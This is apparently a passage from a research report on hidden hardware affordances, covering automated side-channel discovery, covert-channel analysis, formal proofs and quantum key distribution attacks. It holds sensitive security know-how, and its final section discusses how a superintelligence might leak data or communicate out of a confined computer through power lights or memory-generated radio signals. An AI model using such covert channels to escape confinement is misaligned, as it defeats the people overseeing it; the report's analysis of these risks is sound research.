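*Osiris* (Weber, Ibrahim et al., 2021) searches for new timing side channels in processors. It builds on the observation that known timing attacks have three steps. The first puts some part of the processor into a known state, the second may change that state, and the third takes a different amount of time depending on whether the state changed. Osiris picks one instruction for each step and runs the combination with and without the middle instruction. If the last instruction's timing differs, Osiris repeats the test in several ways to rule out accidental results.

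The researchers gave Osiris this three-step form and a published list of 14,039 instruction variants, but no description of the processor's internal design. On the oldest of the five Intel and AMD processors they tested, an ordinary program could run 3,377 of the variants. That gives $3{,}377^3$, or about 38.5 billion, combinations, few enough that Osiris could try them all in nearly five days without anything to guide the search.

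Osiris found 68,597 suspicious combinations on a laptop processor. Many were different ways of triggering the same effect, and it grouped them into 16 clusters for people to examine. After 21 days of searching, the researchers had rediscovered two known side channels and found four new ones. They used one of the new ones, which involves the instruction for generating random numbers, to send 95 bits a second between virtual machines on Amazon's cloud.

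The three-step form made the search feasible but also limited what it could find. Weber and colleagues list 12 known timing channels, and their approach could find only five of them. Most of the others need several instructions in a step or particular memory addresses. Allowing two instructions in every step would square the number of combinations, and at the same speed the search would take over 500 million years.

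*Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) searches for new ways that transient execution can leave traces in the cache, a known side channel. Processors leak in many known ways, so the tool separates new leaks from expected ones using a contract, a written specification of what a processor may reveal. For example, a contract might permit an observer to learn which addresses a program reads, but only along the path the program actually takes.

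Revizor runs a short random program on a real processor with many random inputs and records which parts of the cache change. A software emulator runs the same program and works out what the contract lets an observer learn. Call the program $P$, two of its inputs $D$ and $D'$, and the processor's internal state at the start $S$. The processor complies with the contract if, for every choice of these,

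$$\text{Contract}(P,D)=\text{Contract}(P,D') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Trace}(P,D,S)=\text{Trace}(P,D',S)$$

If two inputs look the same to an observer who learns only what the contract permits, they must also produce the same cache trace. Any pair of inputs that breaks this rule reveals an unexpected leak. The test compares cache traces only with each other, so it needs no model of the processor's internal design.

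The researchers tested two generations of Intel processor. They began with a contract that permitted no leaks from transient execution, then changed it to permit each known leak and searched again for subtler ones. Revizor found four known kinds of leak, three within eight minutes on average and the fourth in 73 minutes. It also found two new variants, in which the time a division takes affects what remains in the cache. Existing defences stopped both, so the researchers did not report them to Intel.

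One of the leaks that Revizor found within minutes was a form of Spectre, which had gone unnoticed for many years. Oleksenko and colleagues explain that many programs trigger such leaks and the tool needs to find only one. But they built Revizor after Spectre was discovered, and designed it to look in the cache for traces of the processor's wrong guesses. The short search times show that the flaw was easy to find once people knew what to measure.

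A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a processor is safe, because Revizor tests only a tiny fraction of possible programs and monitors a single cache. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) extended Revizor to test the boundaries that separate programs, operating systems and virtual machines. In 88 machine-days on six Intel and AMD processors, the extended tool found every known type of leak that the set-up could reveal, plus four new leaks, one of which exposed data from one virtual machine to another. It raised only two false alarms. People still chose which boundaries to test and investigated the results.

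### A guessing game with a cache

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) used it to find cache attacks by turning them into a guessing game. A victim program uses a secret memory address. The learning program can read a memory location and see whether it was in the cache, let the victim run, or guess the secret. In some versions it can also clear a location from the cache.

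The program gains 1 point for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. It also loses a hundredth of a point or less for each step it takes before guessing. With two possible secrets, random guessing earns nothing on average, so the program gains only by finding a short series of steps that reveals the answer. *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that this approach works with any cache structure, as long as the program can act and observe.

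On three Intel processors, AutoCAT found attacks within several hours that guessed correctly at least 99.3% of the time. It did not need to be given each cache's rule for discarding old data, and most of these rules were not officially documented. Working out one such rule by hand can take up to 100 hours, and an expert would still have to design the attack.

AutoCAT also found an attack on a simulated cache with a special defence after about an hour of training. An earlier formal analysis had concluded that the cache was secure in the same setting, but it used a simplified model of the cache, while AutoCAT used a more detailed one.

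Most of the attacks belonged to known families, although some took fewer steps than the textbook versions. One new attack avoids detectors that count the victim's cache misses, and on real processors it leaked data up to 71% faster than the best earlier attack of its type. Luo and colleagues had to inspect the results themselves to recognise it as new. Their hardware tests were also easier than a real attack would be, because the attacker and victim ran inside one process and the learning program controlled when the victim ran.

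### Zenbleed

In May 2023 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, reported a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors that lets one program read data belonging to another. His write-up, *Zenbleed*, explains that the flaw involves registers, the small stores that hold the numbers a processor is working on. To clear the upper half of a large register, the processor marks it as zero and frees the storage for other uses. If the processor did this after wrongly guessing which instructions came next, it has to undo the change. In rare circumstances it only removes the mark, although the storage may by then contain another program's data. This lets an attacker read about 30 kb a second from each core.

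Processor makers also fuzz their own products extensively, and Ormandy suggests two reasons why this search found a flaw that theirs had missed. One is that the fuzzer had better feedback. It used the processor's counters of internal events to favour programs that caused interesting ones. This led it to an obscure optimisation that the flaw depends on, without any hint from Ormandy.

The fuzzer also used a new way to recognise a wrong result. It ran each random program twice, once as generated and once with extra instructions that limited the processor's ability to work ahead or do several things at once. Both versions should finish with the same result, so a difference suggests a fault in the processor. This check would not have found Spectre, which leaves every program's final result correct.

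### Language models as searchers

People designed the tests in all these searches. Agents based on language models can take over part of that work because they can read documents and write and run programs. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) credits a 2023 system called AgentSCA with the first use of such an agent on physical side channels. The model reads a description of the hardware, writes a script to probe it, and revises the script based on statistical measurements. The survey's description gives no success rate.

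*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) presents SCAgent, which divides the search for side channels between a proposer and a verifier. The proposer suggests new channels based on documentation, a list of known channels and an event an attacker might want to detect. The verifier checks them, and the results inform the next suggestions. Osiris tried every combination, whereas SCAgent uses documentation to choose where to look. This could suit flaws like Spectre, where the manuals described the parts but few people considered them together.

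*uGen* (2026) has agents write demonstrations of attacks on processors. Writing a working demonstration of a known attack takes skill, but it doesn't require discovering a flaw. *ProcReverser* (2026) has several agents reverse-engineer a processor's hidden design to look for vulnerabilities. *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal* (TechRadar opinion piece, August 2026) argues that hardware flaws still require specialist expertise.

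### Weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms

Clearer figures exist for language models in cryptography, where finding a flaw may require no hardware beyond a computer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) distinguishes mistakes in programs that carry out encryption from mathematical weaknesses in the algorithms themselves. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model had already found flaws of the first kind and had now found some of the second.

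One result was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the attack recovers a secret key in about 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server, but only for a version of HAWK set as a challenge. The other result made an attack on AES, a widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. That attack covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and still needs an impractical amount of data. The model did most of the research, and people directed it and verified the results.

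Anthropic says neither result affects systems in use. SC Media adds that the HAWK attack does not work against the other signature schemes that NIST, the US standards agency, was considering, and that HAWK remained a candidate.

The weaknesses in HAWK and AES follow from published rules, so they are not hidden affordances. The definition of a cipher is complete, because a cipher as such has no temperature, wiring or running time, and people can find and check any mathematical weakness in it by reasoning and calculation. Kocher's timing attack exploits running time, so it can work however sound the mathematics is. The HAWK and AES results show that AI models can find consequences of a complete description that experts had missed, but not that the same models could find an electrical effect that no description mentions.

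### How each case came to light

The table compares how people or programs found the main cases. The last column is a rough judgement of what the finder, or the people who built the search, had to know beforehand.

| Case | How found | Feedback | Prior knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak from the 131-B2 cipher machine | Accident | Spikes on an oscilloscope | Moderate: how the machine encrypts |
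| Kocher's timing attack | Expert reasoning | Running times | High: the algorithm and how software carries it out |
| Evolved tone discriminator | Guided search | A graded score for each circuit | Low: nothing about the effect it used |
| Evolved radio | Guided search for something else | A graded score for each circuit | Low: nothing about radio reception |
| Rowhammer fault | Probably reliability testing | Flipped bits | High: how memory chips work |
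| Rowhammer takeover | Expert reasoning | Flipped bits in repeatable places | High: memory and operating systems |
| TRRespass and Blacksmith attacks | Blind search within limits set by experts | Flipped bits | Moderate: general features of the defences |
| Spectre and Meltdown | Expert reasoning | Times of cache reads | High: processor design and cache attacks |
| Osiris side channels | Blind search | Differences in timing | Low: an instruction list and a three-step form |
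| Revizor leaks | Mostly blind search | Cache traces that break a contract | Moderate: known leaks and where to look |
| AutoCAT attacks | Guided search | Cache hits and misses, and a reward | Low: the available actions |
| Zenbleed | Guided search | Event counters and mismatched results | Moderate: what the counters measure |
| Radio reception by devices without a radio | Expert reasoning, then blind search | Changes in readings | Moderate: how radio waves disturb circuits |
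| HAWK and AES weaknesses | Reasoning by an AI model, with human direction | Calculation | High: published cryptography |

Nearly every physical case required access to a device, but for different reasons. Researchers could have found Spectre from a complete processor design, but those outside the chip makers needed real processors, partly because the makers kept their designs secret. The full digital design of Thompson's circuit would not have helped, because it left out the physical effect the circuit used to keep time. AutoCAT found some of its attacks in simulated caches, where the simulator's author had already decided what a cache can do.

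Computation helped most where the search space was small or contained many solutions. Osiris could try every combination, and Revizor needed to find only one of many programs that leak. Thompson's search space was enormous, but the score rewarded small improvements toward a solution. Blacksmith's early random searches had none of these advantages and failed on half the modules. Blacksmith's later success on all 40 modules is the closest the table comes to a controlled test of what reasoning adds.

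Human reasoning also determined what the processor tools looked for. People had identified timing channels and transient execution as dangers before anyone built Osiris or Revizor, and most of the tools' discoveries were new examples of known kinds of flaw. The evolved circuits are the clearest exception, because they used stray capacitance or radio signals although nobody had directed the searches towards them. People also had to work out which of the security tools' odd results an attacker could use.

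The table can't show how often each method succeeds, because it lists almost only successes. Fogh published a failed attempt to read kernel memory, but researchers seldom report searches that find nothing. Without such reports, nobody can calculate how much searching or expert effort a typical discovery takes.

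## Whether hidden affordances can be listed or bounded in advance

The searches described so far began after manufacturers had sold the devices. A designer who wants to deal with hidden affordances earlier can try to list and block them all, or can limit the effects any of them could have, including those nobody has thought of. Computer scientists have been working on the first approach since the early 1970s.

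### Lampson's list of leaks

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to stop it passing the data to its owner. He assumed that the computer already blocked all unauthorised access to files. His examples show how the data could still get out:

- The program can remember the data and hand it over the next time its owner runs it.
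- It can write the data to a file its owner can read, or send a message.
- It can encode the data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. A standard form of bill reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits.
- It can open and close a file that the owner's program is also trying to open. If the system lets only one of them in at a time, each success or failure conveys a bit.
- It can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk, while another program watches the computer speed up and slow down.

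Lampson called the last of these a covert channel. He pointed out that, with a suitable code, even the slightest effect on the computer's speed would get the message through.

A trustworthy operating system would have to block every such path, so someone would have to list them. Lampson thought the number was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every path in even a moderately complex system. He treated his examples as a complete list for the sake of argument, because they covered everything he could think of.

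The last example is broad enough to include the cache timing that Spectre uses, although the note does not mention caches. But Spectre and Meltdown also bypass the access controls that Lampson assumed would work. The receiver in his examples is always another program or the owner reading a file or bill, never a radio or microphone outside the computer. By then, the NSA had been dealing in secret with emissions that such devices can pick up for about twenty years.

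According to a Purdue lecture, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close most of the channels Lampson listed with little loss of speed, but that closing the covert ones would slow the system unreasonably. To remove timing channels, the system would have to show each program a virtual clock that advanced only with that program's activity. Lipner doubted that this was possible, because users can also tell the time without the computer.

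### A table of shared resources

A formal proof does not remove the need to list hidden affordances. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Jonathan Millen recalls that he had just proved that a secure operating-system kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of rules for keeping secret data from users without clearance. The kernel's designer then explained in a meeting how a program with secret data could signal to one without clearance by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but the model's rules did not cover the disk quota.

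Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, offered a systematic way to look for such channels. The analyst makes a table with a row for each attribute that programs share and a column for each operation they can perform. Each cell records whether the operation can change the attribute, reveal something about it, or both. Here is a small table for Millen's kernel, made up for illustration:

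| Shared attribute | Create a file | Delete a file | Read a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of files | Changes | Changes | Reveals |
| Space left in the quota | Changes and reveals | Changes | No effect |

Creating a file reveals whether any space is left, because the attempt fails when there is none. The analyst looks for any row that one program can change and another can learn about, even though the rules forbid the two to communicate. Access controls protect the first row of this table, but the second is an open channel. The analyst must also follow indirect paths, since an operation that copies one attribute into another lets a program learn about the original by reading the copy.

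Kemmerer said he aimed to "increase confidence" that analysts had found every channel, which is weaker than a guarantee. The method checks every combination of row and column, but analysts have to think of the rows themselves, and nothing in the method suggests adding one for the electric charge in neighbouring memory cells. An analyst who added that row would have had to write "changes" under "Read a file", and would have found Rowhammer.

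Other methods had the opposite fault. Millen recalls that tools for tracing information flow through a formal specification reported channels that did not exist. The tools also examined specifications instead of the actual code, and few programmers wanted to write specifications, so people used the tools only a few times. Analysts could not agree on how to classify some channels. One example was hard to classify because it depended on where a program had left the arm of a disk drive, and that position is stored but another program detects it through timing.

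*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* observes that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Searching for mistakes will therefore miss many covert channels. Millen reports that when someone at a workshop asked whether any malicious party had ever tried to exploit covert channels, Bob Morris answered "Yes", apparently without giving details.

### Fifty billion billion pairs

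Suppose an analyst tried to include every physical interaction on a chip. With $n$ transistors, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Ten billion transistors form about $5\times10^{19}$ pairs. Checking a billion pairs a second would take about 1,600 years, and there are over three billion times as many groups of three.

Most of those pairs do not matter, because electrical disturbances weaken with distance. If each transistor noticeably affected only its ten nearest neighbours, there would be at most $10^{11}$ pairs, and checking them at the same speed would take under two minutes. Rowhammer mostly affects adjacent rows, so a check of neighbours would have included it. But checking only neighbours could miss effects that travel through something the whole chip shares, such as its power supply, its temperature or the clock frequency that Hertzbleed exploits.

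Even a complete list of interactions would not be a list of affordances, because whether an interaction is useful depends on what an agent wants and what else is in the machine. A flipped bit might spoil one pixel of a photograph, or it might give an attacker control of the computer if it is in a page table. To list the affordances in advance, an analyst would need to consider every program the memory might hold and every goal an attacker might have.

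### Weird machines

Thomas Dullien, who had earlier helped demonstrate the first takeovers using Rowhammer, developed a theory of what attackers do with such faults. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the idea to a talk that described hacking as finding a machine inside the target and programming it with specially made inputs. Dullien turned this idea into a set of definitions in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*.

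Dullien starts from the machine the programmer intends, which has a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Software makes a general-purpose computer imitate that machine. The computer has far more possible states than the imitation needs, and Dullien divides them into three groups:

$$Q_{\text{cpu}} = Q_{\text{sane}} \cup Q_{\text{transitory}} \cup Q_{\text{weird}}$$

A sane state represents a state of the intended machine. The computer passes through transitory states on its way from one sane state to the next. All other states are weird, and a programming error or a hardware fault such as Rowhammer can put the computer into one of them.

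When that happens, the software keeps applying its usual steps to data they were never meant for, and each new input makes it do something the programmer did not plan. The inputs act as instructions to an unintended computer, which Dullien calls a weird machine. An exploit is a program for that machine that breaks one of the system's security rules.

A weird machine's instructions are undocumented, so an attacker has to work them out from the software and the fault. Nobody knows beforehand how many states the machine can reach or how powerful it is. Dullien thinks this may be one reason experts so often misjudge whether a fault is exploitable. Many did not believe, for example, that attackers could exploit random bit flips caused by failing hardware.

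Spectre does not fit this definition if the intended machine is the one described by the instruction set. The victim's registers and memory hold the correct values throughout, so the computer never enters a weird state. The definition covers hidden affordances that corrupt a machine but not those that only reveal what it is doing.

### One bit flip that gains nothing

Dullien also shows that a programmer can sometimes defeat an attacker without knowing what the attacker will try. The example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under a 32-bit password, and releases a secret to anyone who sends its password. An attacker who can only guess has at most an $N/2^{32}$ chance of success after sending $N$ messages. Dullien then gives the attacker the unrealistic power to pause the program at any moment and flip any one bit of memory outside seven protected cells.

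An attacker can exploit one version of the server, which keeps its records in linked lists. Each record holds a password, a secret and the location of the next record. The attacker flips a bit in one of the locations, so that the server reads from the wrong place and treats one of the attacker's own secrets as a password. When the attacker sends that secret, the server deletes the misread record, which overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker then sends that number and receives the victim's secret.

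The other version keeps passwords and secrets in a plain table and searches it from the top. Here the flip can only alter a password or a secret, or produce a duplicate or blank entry. Dullien proves that an attacker who cannot flip bits could get the same results by sending at most 10,000 extra messages. The chance of success with the flip is therefore at most

$$\frac{N+10{,}000}{2^{32}}$$

The flip adds no more than about 1 in 430,000 to the attacker's chances. This bound holds for every possible sequence of messages, and proving it did not require listing any attacks. The proof assumes that the attacker flips only one bit, whereas Rowhammer can flip thousands. The model also has no clock, so the proof does not cover timing.

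### Uses that nobody can state in advance

The argument that the uses of a screwdriver cannot be listed comes from a larger theory about evolution. Physicists first choose a phase space, the set of all states a system could be in, then look for laws that determine the system's path through it. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that nobody can do this for evolution, because new functions keep adding to the phase space.

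One of their examples is the swim bladder, which keeps a fish from sinking or rising. It evolved from the lungs of certain fish after water got into them. Once it existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live inside it, so one new function made further ones possible. They argue that nobody could name all the new uses that might evolve for parts of the human body in the next three million years, because nobody can name all the environments in which people might live or know when the list was complete.

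They consider a possible counterexample from physics, where the number of particles in a system can change, which also changes the number of dimensions in its phase space. They reply that each new particle is of a known kind with known properties, but a new biological function is not of a known kind.

The argument is weakest in its claim that uses cannot be put in order. Any use that a person can describe in a finite sentence has a place in a list of all finite sentences, arranged by length and then alphabetically. A computer could print that list forever without skipping a sentence, but nobody has a way to pick out the sentences that describe something that works.

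With electronic circuits, too, it is easier to list the configurations than to find out what they can do. A programmer could easily write a loop that generates all $2^{1800}$ configurations in Thompson's search space, including the tone discriminator. But the bits alone don't show that this configuration can time a pulse on a real chip at 31 °C. That has to be tested, and the result can change with the chip, the temperature and the equipment in the room.

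### The evolved radio as a counterexample

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) conclude in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that algorithms cannot identify or exploit new affordances, and that true artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible with today's computational methods. They say that a program works by deduction from an ontology, meaning the objects, properties and relations that its programmer has defined. They compare this ontology to Lego bricks, whose shapes set the rules for how they fit together. Those rules allow a huge number of combinations, but a person with sticky tape and a knife can do things with the bricks that the rules do not cover.

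They extend this conclusion to robots, which can touch and sense the physical world. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. Moving at random, the robot may bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it cannot tell that these properties matter to the task and that the block's moving left does not. If the task takes several steps and none of them brings the goal measurably closer, the robot can succeed only by luck.

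Layzell's evolved radio seems to be a direct counterexample. A genetic algorithm is an ordinary program, and nothing in Layzell's program represented radio waves, aerials or the computers across the room. The search still produced circuits that used all three. Bird and Layzell call such a device "epistemically autonomous", meaning that it is not limited to the information channels its experimenter specified.

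The argument fails here because the program combined deduction with measurements from a physical circuit, and nobody could have deduced those measurements from the program. The program represented only switches and scores, but the scores depended on everything that affected the voltage.

Roli and colleagues do not discuss the radio, but their answers to other objections suggest a reply. They say that when a machine-learning system finds an unexpected pattern, people have still chosen the goal and the measure of success. Layzell's fitness function included a reward for amplitude, without which the search would have been in much the same position as the robot with the coconut. The program also recorded only a high score and never identified anything as a radio. Two people with an oscilloscope worked out what had happened.

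This reply shows that the search had no goals or understanding of its own, but it includes the concession that an algorithm can exploit an affordance nobody listed. It is also hard to reconcile with Kauffman's account of evolution. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, evolution finds a new use for a molecule when a heritable variation happens to help a cell survive and natural selection preserves it. The cell does not need to know what the molecule is doing. If that counts as finding a use, so does Layzell's search. Roli and colleagues would say that an organism differs because it maintains itself and so has something at stake. Jaeger still defends a version of this view, and said in July 2026 on Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) that judging which problems are relevant separates organisms from AI. Whether or not Jaeger is right, an attacker can supply the goal and leave the searching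 to a program.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

Formal proofs, rather than listing affordances, show that nothing in a mathematical model of a system can break a stated rule. The best-known example is the verification of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers proved that the code does only what a precise specification allows and, for some processors, extended the proof to the machine code. They also proved that the kernel enforces certain security rules, including confidentiality.

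seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what has to be true for these results to apply to a real computer. The main assumptions are:

- About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, are correct.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions.
- The kernel's low-level code manages the caches correctly.
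- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or do not misbehave.
- For confidentiality, the model includes every relevant channel through which information could leak.

The developers acknowledge that the last assumption is false. The confidentiality proof remains valid, but it covers only the channels in the model, which do not include timing. Rowhammer breaks the second assumption because it changes memory that no one has written to. All the guarantees then no longer hold, including the one that the kernel works correctly.

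The proofs still greatly reduce the work of checking the system, since people can examine a short list of assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code. But some assumptions are much broader than others. An expert can read 340 lines of code in a day or two, while the assumption that the hardware behaves as modelled covers every physical effect in this report.

Proofs about other software rest on similar assumptions. For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This covers a vast number of inputs that nobody has tried. But the proof applies only when the processor and memory work as described, so it does not cover a bit flipped by hammering.

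### A contract with the hardware

Researchers are now trying to bring timing inside seL4's proofs, which requires promises from the makers of processors. Sison, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes the contract they need. Whenever two programs must not communicate, every part of the processor whose state can affect timing has to meet one of two conditions:

1. The operating system can divide it, giving each program a part that the other never uses.
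2. The operating system can reset it before switching programs, and then wait until a fixed time so that the length of the reset reveals nothing.

Large caches can meet the first condition, although often only by being divided into equal blocks, which wastes memory. The small caches and branch predictors inside each processor core cannot, so they need a reset. Qian Ge tested x86 and Arm processors and found that they had no instruction to reset many of these parts, and some gave no way to switch them off. Some timing channels on those processors could not be closed. Software can try to replace old data by loading new data, but the researchers could not verify that this works without knowing each cache's exact rule for discarding data, which makers often keep secret.

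A group at UNSW Sydney and ETH Zürich has since built a RISC-V processor with the missing features, including a single instruction that resets all the state in a core and waits until a set time. The proof that seL4 uses them correctly is unfinished.

The contract replaces a list of attacks with a much shorter list of processor parts, which the maker is well placed to write. That list can still be incomplete. The parts Sison names are caches, buffers and predictors, but Hertzbleed works through the processor's clock frequency.

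Sison reports that nobody has yet proved that seL4's specification provides everything its English manual leads programmers to expect. For example, the published proofs do not establish what a program can rely on when it resumes after waiting for a message from another program. Proofs for some of the unproved cases are almost complete.

### Limits that need no list

For customers who could tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested the less demanding approach of limiting how much information a covert channel could carry. Noise margins deal with electrical noise in the same way.

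Millen describes one of the simplest methods, a setting that makes every request to the operating system take longer. If each request can leak at most one bit and takes at least 100 milliseconds, no scheme based on these requests can leak more than 10 bits a second. Another method, called fuzzy time, adds small random errors to the computer's clock.

How low the limit must be depends on the secret. US government guidelines once described 100 bits a second as a high rate of leakage, partly because many computer terminals ran at that speed. Millen points out that a 512-bit key would leak in under nine minutes at one bit a second. A limit applies only to the path it was designed for. Two programs can signal through a shared cache without making requests to the operating system, so slowing those requests does not slow the signalling.

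Shielding limits a whole class of physical signals at once. Guri's radio signal from memory, 6.3 times as strong as the noise at 7 metres, could carry at most about 2,900 bits a second over 1,000 hertz. An enclosure that weakens radio waves by 60 decibels lets through a millionth of the power, and the Shannon–Hartley limit becomes

$$1{,}000 \times \log_2\left(1 + 6.3\times10^{-6}\right) \approx 0.009 \text{ bits per second}$$

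No code, including any not yet invented, can reliably send data faster than the channel's capacity. But a 4,096-bit key could still leak in a little over five days if the attacker came close to that limit, and a better aerial would raise the limit. Low-frequency magnetic fields would also pass through many shielded enclosures. A designer therefore still needs a list of the ways a signal can travel, such as radio, magnetism, light, sound, heat and current in a wire. That list is short and comes from physics, but there is no obvious end to the devices that might produce such signals.

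A one-way link limits the direction in which data can travel. In a typical data diode, a light source on one side shines into a sensor on the other, and nothing carries signals back, so the sender cannot find out whether its data arrived. The NRL Data Pump, a US Navy design, allows acknowledgements to return but delays them at random so that their timing reveals less. Even a data diode depends on its parts having only one use. The laser attack on indicator lights worked because a part meant only to emit light could also receive it.

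### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) provides a demanding test of limits without lists, because its security proofs cover every form of eavesdropping that quantum physics permits. Two people, usually called Alice and Bob, use it to create a shared secret key. In the original scheme, which Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984, it works like this:

1. Alice sends Bob single particles of light, or photons. She encodes each bit in the photon's polarisation, using one of two settings chosen at random.
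2. Bob measures each photon with one of the same two settings, also chosen at random. If his setting matches Alice's, he gets her bit. Otherwise his result is random.
3. They announce their settings publicly and keep only the bits for which the settings matched.
4. They compare a sample of those bits to look for errors.

An eavesdropper, Eve, cannot copy a photon without risking a change to it. Suppose she measures each one and sends Bob a replacement. She picks the wrong setting half the time, and Bob then gets the wrong bit half the time, so a quarter of the compared bits disagree. The probability that 100 compared bits show no error is $0.75^{100}$, or about 3 in ten trillion. More general proofs limit what Eve can learn by any method at a given error rate. For the ideal scheme, the fraction of bits that Alice and Bob can turn into a secret key is

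$$r = 1 - 2h(e), \qquad h(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

where $e$ is the error rate. The fraction reaches zero at an error rate of about 11%, and above that they discard everything.

In 2010 Lydersen and colleagues showed, in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*, that an eavesdropper could learn the whole key from two commercial systems without causing extra errors. The systems' detectors normally respond to a single photon, but under steady bright light they behave like ordinary light meters and register only pulses above a certain brightness.

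Eve blinds Bob's detectors in this way, measures Alice's photons herself, and sends Bob a bright pulse for each result. If Bob uses Eve's setting, all the light reaches one detector, which registers the bit Eve chose. If he uses the other setting, the light splits between two detectors, neither half is bright enough to register, and Bob records no bit. The missing bits look like ordinary losses, which are common in optical fibre.

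The proof was mathematically correct, but it described detectors that respond to single photons, and the real ones could also work in a way that the proof left out. Manufacturers can add a sensor that detects bright light. This deals with the attack, but it means designers are again listing attacks one at a time. In 2012 Lo, Curty and Qi proposed a more general remedy, in which Alice and Bob both send photons to a measuring station that they do not need to trust. Their method needs no assumptions about the detectors, but it still needs those about the light sources.

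### Trusting the results instead of the device

Device-independent QKD drops most of the remaining assumptions. Alice and Bob each have a box that they treat as completely unknown, and they judge the boxes only by their results. Each box has two test settings and answers +1 or −1. Let $E_{xy}$ be the average product of the two answers when Alice uses setting $x$ and Bob uses setting $y$. They calculate

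$$S = E_{11}+E_{12}+E_{21}-E_{22}$$

If the boxes cannot communicate during a test and simply follow instructions prepared beforehand, $S$ cannot exceed 2. Pairs of entangled particles, whose results are linked more closely than any prepared instructions allow, can reach $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83. The closer $S$ is to that maximum, the less anyone else can know about the answers. For a broad class of attacks, Eve's information about each key bit is at most

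$$h\left(\frac{1+\sqrt{S^2/4-1}}{2}\right)$$

with $h$ as before. At $S=2$ she may know the whole bit, at 2.6 at most about 0.42 of a bit, and at the maximum nothing. Later proofs extend the security to attacks of any kind. A blinded detector does not need to be on anyone's list, because if Alice and Bob count every missed detection as an answer, the blinding lowers $S$.

Device-independent quantum key distribution (QKD) is much slower than conventional QKD. In *Experimental quantum key distribution certified by Bell's theorem*, Nadlinger and colleagues (2022) produced a key of 95,628 bits in about eight hours, or a little over 3 bits a second, using two trapped ions about 2 metres apart. In 2026, Jian-Wei Pan's group at the University of Science and Technology of China reported an experiment with single atoms linked by 11 kilometres of fibre, in *Device-independent quantum key distribution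 over 100 km with single atoms*. It collected 1.2 million entangled pairs in 624 hours, enough for an estimated 0.112 secret bits per pair, or about 0.06 bits a second. The group also measured links good enough to yield a key at up to 100 kilometres, assuming an unlimited number of pairs. By comparison, conventional QKD had exceeded 110 million bits a second over 10 kilometres of fibre by 2023.

Alice and Bob must still choose their settings at random, trust the computers that process the results, and keep their laboratories sealed. A high value of $S$ shows that nobody else knew the answers when the boxes produced them, but a box could still contain a transmitter that broadcasts them afterwards. Any radio, sound or heat channel that can leak data from an air-gapped computer could also leak the answers from a box.

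A box can even leak without a transmitter. In *Memory attacks on device-independent quantum cryptography* (2013), Barrett, Colbeck and Kent showed that a dishonest box could store one day's key and reveal it later through the results that Alice and Bob discuss publicly. This is the first leak on Lampson's list, in which a program keeps its customer's data until its owner can collect it. Lampson proposed that a confined program keep no memory between uses. Barrett and colleagues suggest destroying or isolating each box after use, which they describe as costly and often impractical.

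## Whether the cases support high returns to intelligence

Designers can limit the effects of an affordance they did not list, but the limits depend on assumptions about the hardware, and an attacker may find a way around those assumptions. An agent much more intelligent than people might find many more ways around them. Some writers go further and expect each gain in intelligence to keep bringing large rewards, citing evolved circuits and side channels as part of the reason.

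### Who draws the inference

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, uses such cases. One chapter imagines a quiz show about what a superintelligence could do. The host asks whether it could learn a secret key by pointing a video camera at a power light, and the sceptical contestant says obviously not. Human researchers had already done this with an iPhone camera and the power light of a speaker that shared a USB hub with a phone. The host then asks whether tearing out a computer's Wi-Fi hardware, speakers, microphones and hard drives would stop a superintelligence inside it from communicating. Removing them would not be enough, because reading memory in the right pattern produces radio signals.

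These examples show what people have done with effects that science understands fairly well. The book predicts that a superintelligence will do its most surprising work where people understand least, such as in biology and the brain. Its general principle is that "the more complicated the gameboard", the greater the advantage of the player who knows and understands more. This restates the rich-domain idea, which predicts who wins but not how much each further gain in understanding is worth.

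Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* argues that a sufficiently intelligent mind needs very little data. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140 and receives pictures from another universe through flickering stars, at one bit a second. Each picture takes about a month and a half to arrive, and people have ten years to study it before the next. From a handful of pictures they work out much of the senders' physics, and they eventually take over the senders' world. The story concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It accepts that a finite amount of data limits what anyone can deduce, since one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but it holds that human science falls far short of that limit.

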